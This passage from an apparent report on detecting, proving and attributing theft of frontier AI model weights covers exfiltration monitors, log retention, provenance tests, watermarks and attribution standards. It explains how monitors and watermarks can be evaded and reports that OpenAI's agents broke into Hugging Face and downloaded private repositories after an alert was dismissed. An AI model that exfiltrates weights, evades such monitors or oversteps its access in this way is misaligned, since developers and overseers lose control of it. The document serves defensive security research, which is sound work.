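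They then calculated a limit on how much hidden information could still get through by adding up the choices the verifier would accept at each token position. A position where it would accept only one token can carry nothing hidden. The limit does not depend on guessing the attacker's tactics. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, less than 0.5 percent of the information could get through, which would slow a theft at least 200-fold. In their example, taking a one-terabyte model would need more than 200 days instead of about one. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) found that an attacker can reduce the slowdown to about 100-fold.

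This method is good for slowing a thief but less reliable as proof of theft. The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 10^-2 in one place and as 10^-2 percent in another, a hundredfold difference that matters when checking millions of tokens. The method also assumes that logs are complete and that the weights cannot leave by another route, such as an employee's laptop, and it flags software bugs as well as thefts. Rinberg and colleagues themselves describe detections as "probabilistic indicators rather than definitive evidence of compromise".

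### The running evidence score

A long run of odd answers is hard to dismiss, even though one alone means little. Rinberg and colleagues left each developer to decide how to combine the evidence. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a way to do this with a monitor that follows a stream of answers, such as all those from one server, and updates a running evidence score after each one.

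Counting disagreements alone would not work, because 41 to 87 percent of harmless answers contained at least one, depending on the model. The monitor therefore measures how close the two leading tokens were. Noise can easily cause a disagreement when they are nearly tied, but seldom when the expected token has a wide lead. The researchers used 125 harmless answers to set seven thresholds for the size of the lead. They used another 125 to estimate how often a harmless answer exceeds each threshold, and deliberately set these estimates high.

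Each threshold has its own score, which starts at 1. After every answer, the monitor updates it as follows:

new score = old score × [1 + λ(A − q)]

Here A is 1 if the answer contained a disagreement beyond the threshold and 0 otherwise, and q is the estimated rate of such disagreements among harmless answers. λ works like the size of a bet, and the monitor sets it using only earlier answers. If q is 10 percent and λ is 2, an answer with such a disagreement multiplies the score by 2.8, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. On harmless traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If the rate of these disagreements rose to 28 percent, the score would typically pass 200 after about 40 answers. The monitor averages the seven scores and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200.

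The alarm threshold is 200 because at most 1 in 200 harmless streams can then be expected to raise a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. Each harmless stream's score starts at 1, never becomes negative, and is not expected to rise on average. Suppose each stream stops if its score reaches 200. If more than 1 in 200 did so, those streams alone would push the average score above 1. This limit holds only if the estimated rates are not too low. The researchers allow another 0.5 percent for that possibility, which brings the overall limit to 1 percent per stream.

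The test of the monitor covered four open-weight models, with 1,000 streams of 250 answers in each setting. Only one of the two simulated attackers knew the monitor's seed. The ranges in the last column cover three rates of leakage.

| Model | Median number of answers before an alarm, attacker without the seed | Streams that raised an alarm, attacker with the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0 to 100% |
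| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0 to 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 5.6 to 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% |

Every stream from the attacker without the seed raised an alarm, and no harmless stream did. The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than 1,000 separate tests would give, because the researchers built each model's 1,000 harmless streams by drawing repeatedly from the same 250 answers. Even so, the monitor did far better than a simple rule that raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. That rule missed every attack made without the seed and raised false alarms on at least 98 percent of harmless streams.

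The last column is probably the safer guide to a serious intrusion, because someone who fully controls a server may also obtain the seed. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat this case as a stress test. The leaks their monitor missed were slow, so they threaten small secrets such as passwords more than terabytes of weights. The monitor also has to learn what harmless traffic looks like while the server is known to be clean. If the intruder is already there, it will learn to treat the leak as normal.

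### Why an alarm is not confirmation

A large developer would monitor many streams at once. With 1,000 servers and a false alarm rate limited to 1 in 200 for each, it should expect up to five false alarms. If there is a 1 percent chance that one of the servers is leaking, and the monitor would certainly catch it, the developer should expect only 0.01 true alarms. The chance that a given alarm is true could therefore be as low as 1 in 500. The actual rate of false alarms may be well below the limit, but a panel could not assume that.

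The developer could raise the alarm line to 200,000, which would limit the chance of a false alarm anywhere among the 1,000 servers to 1 in 200. Because the score grows by multiplication, reaching the higher line would take only a little over twice as many answers. An alarm would then be true about two times in three under the same assumptions, which seems to satisfy the sample clause. But the higher line would not reduce the 0.5 percent risk that the estimated rates were too low. If all the servers relied on the same estimates, that mistake could cause many false alarms at once.

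A "true" alarm in this calculation means only that a server's answers no longer match the expected pattern, which a software update could cause. Even a real leak might consist of customers' questions or a fragment of the weights. An alarm is a strong reason to isolate the server and make an image of its memory, but it can't establish on its own that a model has left the developer's systems.

### How far back the logs must reach

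If weights leave slowly, the first traces may be old by the time the last piece is out. Brown and colleagues offer a simple model of how long this takes:

T = Mc/(ENs)

T is the time in days, M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the compressed size as a fraction of the original. E is the amount of data each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the fraction of the data that carries the weights. For a service that sends only text, the paper takes M as 2.88 × 10^13 bits (the 3.6 terabytes estimated for GPT-4), E as 240,000 bits (ten pages), N as 200,000 and s as 0.1. This gives 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with c at 1/32.

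Microsoft's 30 days of logs would cover about a sixth of the shorter period, 188 days, and only if someone discovered the theft on the day it ended. To reconstruct the whole theft, a developer needs logs that cover both the transfer and the time until discovery. If it kept logs for a year, it would have to notice a 188-day theft within about six months of the end. Intruders' dwell times, covered later, suggest that a year of logs may not be enough. Keeping logs for 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, would serve little purpose, because the model would be obsolete long before the theft ended.

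These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The values for N and s are upper estimates, so a thief with fewer accounts would need longer. A service that also sends images or video would shorten the times. The compression of 1/32 is extreme and would probably damage the model. Most importantly, the formula holds only if the developer inspects all outgoing traffic and the weights can leave only inside answers. It does not cover a thief with physical access, who could copy the files to a drive. For such a theft, the logs need to cover only the time between the copying and its discovery, but they must include the records of that particular machine and building.

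Privacy is a bigger obstacle than storage, because customers may not want a developer to keep their conversations for half a year. The paper assumes 100 million daily users, whose text answers would amount to 3 terabytes a day. Over 188 days that is about 560 terabytes, a small amount for a company that runs data centres. Access and traffic records raise fewer objections, so a treaty could reasonably require developers to keep those for longer.

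### Thefts that leave little trace

An employee who works with the weights every day can open them without breaking any rule, and the access log will contain nothing unusual. Copying them to a portable drive creates no outgoing network traffic. The remaining evidence is the computer's record of the drive, if it keeps one, along with the building's records and colleagues' testimony. Any of these may have an innocent explanation.

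Thieves could also take the weights through a compromised supplier. A cloud company or maintenance contractor may have its own access to the machines that hold the weights, so the theft might not appear in the developer's logs even if they are complete. The evidence would be in the supplier's systems, perhaps in another country, and a panel that could question only the developer would probably reach the wrong answer.

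An intruder with administrator rights may also delete or alter the logs. Rinberg and colleagues recommend a ledger that accepts new entries but no changes. The ledger calculates a short checksum from each record and combines the checksums into one value, which other systems also store. Changing an old record would change the combined value, so an intruder would have to compromise many systems at once to hide the change. The ledger offers no protection if a record was false when written or was never written at all. A gap in the logs at a critical hour is suspicious, but it doesn't show what data left during that time.

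Self-exfiltration may leave better traces than these cases, because developers often record what their models write and which tools they use. Staeves and colleagues judge that established forensic techniques are enough to reconstruct an AI system's actions from such records. But someone still has to understand the records in time. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its agents on June 27, 2026, but the staff on call linked the activity to a test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later.

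A statement that investigators "found no evidence" that the weights left the developer's systems is only as reliable as the records they searched. A panel should ask which logs existed, what period they covered and who could have changed them.

### Access and removal

Proving that an intruder reached the weights is usually easier than proving that the intruder took them. In its July 16, 2026 disclosure of a break-in, for example, Hugging Face confirmed unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, but it was still assessing whether the incident had affected any customer data.

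OpenAI's later report distinguishes more finely between what its agents "accessed" (production credentials and limited internal data) and what they "downloaded" (four private code repositories). OpenAI had unusually good evidence because the attackers were its own agents and it could examine the systems they had worked from, whereas the victim of an ordinary theft does not have the thief's records.

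The distinction between access and theft depends partly on how the developer stores the weights. If an intruder reached the encrypted files but never obtained the decryption key, a copy would be useless, and a reliable log of key use could be enough to end the alarm. If the intruder had both the files and the key, and the traffic records for that period no longer exist, nobody can show that the weights stayed inside the developer's systems. It is then prudent to acknowledge publicly that the weights may have left, rather than treat the missing records as reassurance.

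### A scale of confidence in exit

The following scale separates what investigators know from what they suspect.

| Level | Evidence that justifies it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exposure | A flaw or lost password would have allowed access to the weights, but no record shows that anyone used it | Whether anything happened |
| 2. Unexplained signal | An alarm, unusual read or traffic peak remains after staff have checked for bugs, updates and scheduled work | Whether there was an intruder |
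| 3. Proven access | Records from two separate systems show that an unauthorised person, program or model opened readable weights | Whether a copy left |
| 4. Probable exit | Besides proven access or an unexplained bulk read, there is an outside transfer of fitting time and size, or a drive that received the files and left the building | Whether the copy was complete and usable |
| 5. Confirmed exit | Investigators find the weights outside the developer's systems, or decrypt a recorded transfer and find them in it | Who has them, and how many copies exist |

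Under the sample clause, level 3 would clearly require the developer's home state to warn the other states, and a strong case at level 2 might too. The duty to respond would normally begin at level 4. A theft by an authorised employee can skip level 3, so a bulk read that nobody can explain may take its place.

Moving from level 2 to level 3 requires a second record that the intruder could not have altered along with the first. Moving to level 4 requires traffic or building records from the right days, and is the step most often ruled out because those records are kept too briefly. Level 5 usually requires evidence from outside the company. In the Microsoft case, investigators discovered one more compromised State Department account by analysing a server they had seized. If they found a frontier model's weights on such a server, they could be certain that the weights had left the developer's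 systems, even if the developer had no log of it.

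## Proving that a model found elsewhere is a stolen copy

Investigators may find model files on a seized server, or notice a new chatbot whose answers resemble the stolen model's. In either case, they need evidence that the model is a copy. If they have the files and the thief has changed nothing, the developer can confirm the match in minutes by comparing a checksum of its own files with a checksum of the files found. But changing a single weight changes the checksum, and a thief has practical reasons to change nearly all of them. Rounding the weights saves memory, and further training removes refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

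Even after a copy has been changed, investigators can use statistical tests to identify it by its fingerprints, which are features that nobody deliberately added to the original model and that its descendants tend to keep. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, the innocent explanation that investigators try to rule out. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if that explanation is true. Which tests are possible depends on whether investigators have the suspect model's weights or can only send it questions.

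### Comparing the weights

The strongest tests need both sets of weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, take as their null hypothesis that the two models began training from separate random weights. Their main test uses the order of the hidden units, of which each layer of a model has thousands. This order is arbitrary. If someone swaps two units along with their connections, the model gives exactly the same answers. Two independently trained models therefore have no reason to have similar units in the same positions, whereas a copy keeps the original order through later training. The test has four steps:

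1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit in one is to every unit in the other.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the positions of the paired units. It is 1 if every unit pairs with the one in the same position, and close to 0 if the pairing is random.
4. Convert the correlation into a p-value and combine the p-values from all layers.

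Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models that share the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. In comparisons with Llama 2, related models had p-values below 2.2 × 10^-308, about the smallest number that standard computer arithmetic can hold, while unrelated models had p-values between 0.16 and 0.88. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had trained a version of Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 originally.

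A thief can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units, which can be done without making the model worse. The researchers therefore built a second test. In many current models, each unit multiplies the results of two sets of weights, so anyone who shuffles one set must shuffle the other in the same way. The second test matches the two models' units twice, once using each set, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Its output is not a proven p-value, but across 141 pairs of unrelated models the results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. Related pairs still scored almost zero, even after the researchers replaced a layer with one retrained from scratch. The test also worked on pruned models, whose makers had removed some of the units, and identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had probably used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

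Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different data order. Four tests at each of four stages of training gave 16 p-values, the lowest being 0.027. They report no false positives, although 0.027 would count as one at the usual cutoff of 0.05. Chance alone would produce about one such value in 16. A panel could avoid such false positives by requiring a p-value below one in a billion, since nearly all the related pairs were far below that.

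Even a tiny p-value rules out only coincidence. The test cannot distinguish a direct copy from two models with a common ancestor, or show which of two models came first. A dishonest developer could download a rival's published model, train it a little further and claim that the result was the original and the rival's model a stolen copy. The secretariat in the sample clause could prevent this by keeping a dated checksum of every listed model. The developer would not have to hand over the weights, so there would be no extra copy to steal. Investigators could take the suspect files to the developer and watch the comparison there.

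### Questioning the model from outside

If the suspect model runs on someone else's servers, investigators may be able to see only its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this situation. It relies on the fact that a fine-tuned model tends to continue sentences as its parent would.

1. Write a large number of unfinished sentences that could continue in many ways, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile".
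2. Give them to the suspect, to the missing model and to several control models that are definitely not the suspect's ancestors.
3. Record how often the suspect's next token is the same as the missing model's, and how often it is the same as each control's.
4. For each control, test whether the difference could be due to chance.

The null hypothesis in step 4 is that the suspect agrees with the missing model no more often than with that control. The statistic is

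z = (μ − μc) / √[2m(1 − m)/T]

where μ is the rate of agreement with the missing model, μc the rate with the control, m the average of the two, and T the number of sentences. If the rates are 45 and 40 percent over 3,000 sentences, z is about 3.9, and a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 23,000 trials. The method reports a match only if the suspect agrees with the missing model significantly more than with every control. A correction for the number of comparisons keeps the overall risk of a chance result at 5 percent.

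The researchers tried the test on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 sentences, 90 to 95 percent of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real parents. The 5 percent limit doesn't determine these rates because it applies to similarity, and two models can be unusually similar without one being descended from the other. Using more sentences made the reported matches less reliable because the test began to detect weaker similarities between models that were not parent and child.

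The reliability of a match depends heavily on the choice of controls. When only four controls were picked at random, 55 percent of reported matches were correct on one set of models and fewer than 10 percent on a more varied set. Good controls for a stolen frontier model would be other frontier models, but there are few of these and most are closed. Investigators could still query many of them through ordinary accounts.

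More recent work confirms that similar answers are weak evidence of copying. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gave 250 factual prompts to 32 open-weight models and compared the 20 most likely next tokens for each prompt. The similarity score for two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Models trained separately on identical data averaged 0.48, fine-tuned models and their bases 0.39, and models with no documented relationship 0.22. Two models trained separately can therefore score higher than a fine-tuned model and its base.

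But each of the first two averages covers only three pairs, and the gap almost disappears after a correction for shared vocabulary. The fine-tuned models were also unusual because their makers had trained them heavily on answers from another model, DeepSeek-R1. A more ordinary pair, the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-32B, scored 0.81. A lightly modified copy should therefore stand out more than the averages suggest. When Wu and colleagues tried to identify the base model of each of five DeepSeek-R1 derivatives, the correct one ranked first only once but was always in the top two. The method is good at identifying a model's family but less reliable for determining which member of that family it was built from.

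*Stemma* (2026) describes another method that needs only queries, based on fine-grained structures in a model's behaviour that derived models often inherit. It reports stronger and more consistent separation between derived and unrelated models than existing methods achieve. Like the other query tests, it would be most useful for deciding which suspect models to examine more closely.

### Using the order of the training data

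A different kind of query test avoids the problem of shared data. Developers normally shuffle their training documents, and models remember the later ones slightly better. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this to test the null hypothesis that the suspect is independent of the developer's training run:

1. Draw a random sample of passages from the developer's training data and note when the model saw each one.
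2. Measure how probable each passage is according to the suspect. Adjust for an unrelated reference model, because some passages are easy for any model to predict.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between these probabilities and the positions in the training order.
4. Convert the correlation into a p-value.

A rival model trained on the same documents in a different order should show no correlation. In a real descendant the correlation is usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over enough passages. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, using 100,000 tokens of text for one family and 5 million for the others. The p-value was 10^-8 or lower in all but six cases. The three models with the highest p-values had lost much of their quality in fine-tuning. The test also suggests that pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model, was trained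 on a different version of the data than its documentation states (p = 10^-60).

The method works best when the suspect's operator reveals token probabilities, but Kuditipudi and colleagues also got low p-values by estimating them from text answers. The developer must have a record of the training order and be willing to show at least part of it. The researchers suggest using only public material, such as the relative order of Wikipedia articles. A panel would also have to check that the order was not invented later, because someone with access to the suspect could measure its probabilities and then write down an order that fits them. Depositing a checksum of the order at the end of training would rule this out.

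### Forensic watermarks

Fingerprints show which model a suspect model comes from, but not which copy. A large developer may have the same weights in a dozen data centres. Brown and colleagues propose giving each copy its own forensic watermark, a hidden 128-bit record of the time and place. The method spreads the bits over randomly chosen weights in one layer, using tiny changes that fine-tuning is unlikely to undo. Marking a copy takes about a tenth of a second on one chip.

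After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole record. The actual error rate was probably well below 3 percent, because recovery succeeded with a code that can correct only about seven errors. The code, BCH(511,447), adds 64 check bits to 447 bits of data. If 3 percent of the 511 bits were wrong, there would be about 15 errors, and recovery would almost always fail. The record fills only 128 of the 447 data bits, so the researchers may have dropped the unused ones and stored 192 bits in total. There would then be about six errors on average, but recovery would still fail in roughly one case in five. A standard 511-bit code that carries 130 bits of data would tolerate more damage, since it can correct 55 errors, or nearly 11 percent.

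The bigger doubt is whether a determined thief could remove the watermark. Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate removal, and the fine-tuning in their experiment was very light compared with the 750 billion tokens of training behind Llemma. A thief with two differently marked copies could compare them to find the altered weights. Adding random noise might also destroy the watermark without much damage to the model. The absence of a watermark therefore does little to clear a suspect, although a readable one is very strong evidence that the model was copied.

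A readable watermark identifies the copy that leaked, but not who took it. Suppose the record shows that the leaked copy was installed in a particular data centre on March 3. Investigators then know that the theft happened after that and whose access logs to examine. The thief could still be an administrator, an intruder with the administrator's password or the model itself. If the developer replaced the watermark every month, investigators would also have a shorter period of logs to search.

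Investigators need the weights to read such a watermark. Staeves and colleagues mention another kind of mark that can be checked without them. The developer has the model memorise an artificial and abnormal piece of data, and anyone who knows the right question can then check for it by asking the model. But all copies made after that training share the mark, so it can't show which copy was stolen.

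### What can imitate or hide a match

The three main tests fail in different ways, so a panel should use more than one where it can.

| Complication | Weight comparison | Agreement of answers | Training order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models come from the same open model | Match | Match possible, unless the open model is a control | No match if the test covers only the developer's own later training |
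| Similar training data | No match | Match possible | No match |
| Distillation | No match | Match possible | Match possible in principle |
| Further training by the thief | Match survives very heavy training | Match weakens | Match weakens, but more queries help |
| Pruning | The second test still finds a match | Match probably weakens | Match probably weakens |
| Merging with another model | Match in any layers that survive | Match probably weakens | Match probably weakens, depending on the mixture |

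The explanation in the first row is hardest to rule out when the missing model is itself built on an open one. Investigators can then compare both models with the open ancestor and look for similarities that the ancestor does not explain. If the developer trained its model from scratch and never published it, a weight match has few innocent explanations. One is that the suspect model's owner holds a licensed copy, which the developer's contracts should reveal.

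Distillation matters because the sample clause excludes it. The weight tests classify a distilled model as independent, as the clause requires. The training-order test may not, because a distilled model has learned from text the developer's model generated and so isn't strictly independent of the developer's training run. A match in that test could, in theory, come from distillation, so a panel should not rely on it alone to prove theft.

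There is less research on thieves who try to hide a match. Nikolić and colleagues assumed that the suspect's owner did not know how the test worked, and they acknowledge that deliberate changes to the answers could weaken it. An operator could add a little randomness or send suspicious-looking questions to a different model. The weight tests are much harder to evade, but the experiments covered only a moderately strong adversary who retrained one layer at a time. A state has the resources to retrain many layers at once, though it would then lose some of the benefit of the theft.

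### Three disputes

Public disputes over copied models show how such evidence works in practice, though none involved theft from a frontier developer's own systems.

In May 2024 a small team that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. Users soon noticed its resemblance to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The strongest evidence was that Llama3-V could read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo slips, with mistakes similar to MiniCPM's, although the MiniCPM team had trained its model to read them from unpublished scans. The private training data had unintentionally worked much like a memorised mark. Comparing the models' full weights would have been less convincing, because both teams had started from Meta's Llama 3. Two of the students apologised, and the team withdrew the model about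 a week after its release.

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a leaked Mistral model under the name Miqu. People who tried it suspected its origin, and within days Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and said that the company had built the model on Llama 2. When Zhu and colleagues later compared Miqu with the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, the p-value was below 2.2 × 10^-308, against 0.571 for the comparison between Llama 2 and the later Llama 3.1. This supports the chief executive's account of the model's ancestry, but it does not show that Miqu came from Mistral, since any other company's model built on Llama 2 would have given the same result. To show that Miqu was Mistral's, investigators would have needed Mistral's own copy of the model or the company's confirmation.

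The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was less conclusive. Huawei published the 72-billion-weight model on June 30, 2025. Four days later, an account called HonestAGI accused the company of deriving it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), the accusers' paper, calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of four matrices per layer and compared how these values changed across the layers of each model. According to zhangxinyue (2025), the correlation between the two models was 0.927, and Huawei's code contained a notice reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

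Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. It said the model was not based on "incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported the lab's statement that it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. The accusers' analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder noted that an archived copy was still available.

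The method behind the 0.927 correlation reduces millions of weights to one number per matrix, and those numbers tend to change gradually from layer to layer. If two unrelated models both have more widely spread weights in their later layers, their curves will correlate strongly. Nobody can turn 0.927 into an error rate without knowing how often unrelated models reach it. The copyright notice shows that Huawei used some of the Qwen team's code, and Huawei's reply is consistent with that, but this doesn't prove that Huawei copied the weights, which are separate files. Both models were public, so anyone with enough computing power could have run a better test. The second test by Zhu and colleagues would have been a good first choice because it can compare models with different architectures.

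### From a test result to a probability

A panel has to decide how likely it is that the suspect is a stolen copy, and neither a p-value nor a correlation gives that probability. It also depends on how plausible the theft was before the test. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a match if the suspect model is a copy, divided by the probability of a match if it is not.

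For example, Nikolić and colleagues tested 100 true parent-child pairs and 100 false ones, with the suspected parent named in advance. Their test found about 89 of the true pairs and reported practically no false matches. But even zero false matches in 100 pairs is compatible with an actual rate of 3 percent, so a cautious likelihood ratio is 0.89/0.03, or about 30.

Suppose the panel initially sees a 5 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that the suspect model is a stolen copy. A match multiplies the odds by 30, which gives 30 to 19, or a probability of 61 percent. That just satisfies the "more likely than not" standard in the sample clause. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities and likelihood ratios.

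| Probability before the test | After a match, ratio 4.5 | After a match, ratio 30 | After a match, ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 23% | 91% |
| 5% | 19% | 61% | 98% |
| 30% | 66% | 93% | 99.8% |

The lowest ratio may be the realistic one for a query test. The researchers chose the false parents at random, but investigators would suspect a real model because it resembles the missing one. If similar training data or distillation caused a false match in 20 percent of such cases, the ratio would fall to about 4.5. The starting probability matters just as much. Good evidence that the weights left the developer could raise it from 5 to 30 percent, and a match on the same query test would then justify much more confidence that the model is a stolen copy.

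A weight comparison with a p-value of 10^-308 has a likelihood ratio far below 10^308, because someone may have mixed up the files, planted the sample or overlooked a common ancestor. If the chance that any of these happened is one in a thousand, the ratio cannot be much higher than 1,000. Once a test reaches that limit, the panel would gain more from checking where the sample came from than from a more sensitive test.

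If the starting probability that a model is a stolen copy is 5 percent, a negative result in the query test would lower it to about 0.6 percent. This holds only if the suspect model's owner did nothing to disguise it. A negative result is much weaker evidence when the suspect is a capable state.

### When there is no sample

A state that steals a frontier model may run it only on isolated computers and never let outsiders query it. This is probably the most important case for an international emergency, and all the tests described so far require access to the model.

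Investigators might still obtain text or code that the model wrote, such as propaganda or malware. Kuditipudi and colleagues designed a version of their test for such output. The developer repeats the last part of the model's training several times with the data in a different order, and checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained versions. With very small models and an unmodified copy, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. With a 7-billion-weight model and 640 tokens, the median p-value was about 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave a value above 0.06. The results of that experiment were less stable because the researchers had only two comparison models.

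For the small models, the test stopped working once the thief had fine-tuned the copy on about 1 percent as much data as the original training used. The test also requires repeating part of the original training, which is expensive. If training GPT-4 cost $78 million, repeating the last 2 percent would cost about $1.6 million each time. Another version avoids the retraining but needs at least several hundred thousand tokens, far more than investigators are likely to find in a piece of malware.

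Even a clear result would not prove theft, because anyone with a customer account can get text from the developer's model. The panel would have to rule out the legitimate service as the source, and the developer could help by searching its saved outputs for the same passages. If those records are complete and the text is not in them, it probably came from a copy that the developer does not control. This is much easier to establish if the developer has never offered the model to customers, since no text from it should exist outside the company.

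Other traces are less direct. Staeves and colleagues list contracts, payments and usage logs for rented hardware among the evidence that AI development can leave behind. A sudden order for chips, or an unexplained jump in a state's cyber capabilities, would be consistent with theft but also with many other explanations. Staeves and colleagues add that investigators have no established way to analyse many of the traces they may find.

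A fragment of the model would be far more useful as evidence than any of this. The weight tests can compare individual layers, and Brown and colleagues put their watermark in a single layer. A defector could therefore bring out one layer on a memory stick instead of several terabytes, and that could be enough to confirm the match, provided that the panel could establish where the stick came from. The accused state could also invite neutral experts to question its model, but they could not easily tell whether it was the right one.

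If none of this is available, the panel has to confirm the theft from evidence of exit, which is enough under the sample clause. At level 4 on the confidence scale (probable exit), the panel could declare an emergency without seeing the copy. At level 3 (proven access), further evidence such as suspicious text or a surge in chip purchases might justify a declaration, but the panel should treat the finding as provisional and review it if a sample turns up.

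## Finding out who took the weights

A panel can establish that weights left a developer's systems, or that a model on a seized server is a copy, without knowing who took the weights. Attribution involves three separate findings: which machines the thief used, which people operated them, and which state, if any, backed those people. Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, drew much the same distinction in 2016.

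The findings can come in any order. Investigators may learn from an intercepted phone call that an intelligence service ordered a theft before anyone has identified the servers involved. More often, they work outwards from the victim's systems, and their uncertainty grows with each step. Suppose they are 95 percent sure which machines were used, 80 percent sure that a certain group was operating them, and 60 percent sure that the group was working for a state. The probability that the whole account is right is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 46 percent, even though each step is more likely than not.

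### From machines to people to a state

If traffic records show 3.6 terabytes going to a rented server in the Netherlands, the server's address leads investigators to a hosting company and its customer records. The customer has probably given a false name, paid in cryptocurrency and connected through another rented or hijacked machine. Investigators then have to trace that machine the same way, perhaps in a country that will not help them. Other kinds of evidence can shorten this search.

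| Evidence | What it helps to identify | How it can mislead | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as servers and domain names | Machines, and groups that used them before | Thieves rent or hijack other people's machines | Victims, hosting companies, security firms |
| Malware | Groups | Groups copy, buy and leak tools | Victims, security firms |
| Working habits | People and groups | Intruders can imitate hours and language | Security firms, intelligence agencies |
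| Payment trails | People, sometimes a sponsor | False identities | Hosting companies, currency exchanges, police |
| Human sources | People and states | Sources lie or misunderstand | Intelligence agencies, police |
| Intercepted communications | People and states | Fragments lack context | Intelligence agencies |

A payment trail was important to the case US prosecutors brought in July 2018 against twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, for hacking Democratic Party organisations. According to the indictment, the officers used one pool of bitcoin to pay for a private network account and for a Malaysian server that hosted a website of leaked documents. The shared bitcoin connected parts of the operation that were meant to look unrelated. The Americans almost certainly needed secret sources too to name the officers and their units. Dutch intelligence had such a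 source on another Russian group. The Dutch press reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence had broken into the group's network and taken over a security camera, which let it see who came to work.

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that attribution is a matter of degree. Investigators gradually reduce uncertainty through technical work on how an intrusion happened, operational work on what kind of attack it was, and a strategic judgement about who was responsible and why. Success depends on the investigators' skill and resources and on the intruder's mistakes. Governments also try harder when more is at stake. The theft of a frontier model would presumably get far more attention than an ordinary intrusion, so the success rate for ordinary intrusions may understate the chance of identifying the thief.

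*A Guide to Cyber Attribution*, published by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2018, lists an intruder's habits as the most important indicator because they are harder to change than tools or servers. Habits may become less useful as evidence when the intruder is an AI agent. An agent has no working hours or native language, and it can use a different method each time if its operator asks.

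### Intelligence judgements, indictments and courts

The guide also asks analysts to give a confidence level for each judgement. The three levels are described in language borrowed from the courts, but courts scrutinise evidence very differently.

| Judgement | Standard | Who tests the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, low confidence | More than half of the evidence points one way, with significant gaps | Other analysts |
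| Intelligence, moderate confidence | Clear and convincing, with only a circumstantial case for alternatives | Other analysts |
| Intelligence, high confidence | Beyond a reasonable doubt, with no reasonable alternative | Other analysts |
| US federal indictment | Probable cause to believe that the accused committed the crime | A grand jury, which normally hears only the prosecution |
| US criminal conviction | Beyond a reasonable doubt | A judge and usually a jury, after the defence has challenged the evidence |
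| Judgment of the International Court of Justice | Varies, but "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges | Judges, normally after hearing both states |

The sample clause's standard of "more likely than not" is closest to low confidence. A high-confidence judgement can rest on secret sources that nobody from the accused state has questioned, even though it sounds as demanding as a conviction. An indictment is often the most detailed public account of a hacking operation. Its formal standard is low, but US prosecutors are supposed to bring charges only if they expect to win at trial. Defendants who stay in Russia or China are unlikely to face trial, and none of the twelve GRU officers has.

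### When a state is responsible

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the international legal test for the third finding in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for a theft by its soldiers or intelligence officers acting in that capacity, even if they exceeded their orders. Under Article 8, it is responsible for a theft by private hackers only if they acted "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state in carrying out the theft.

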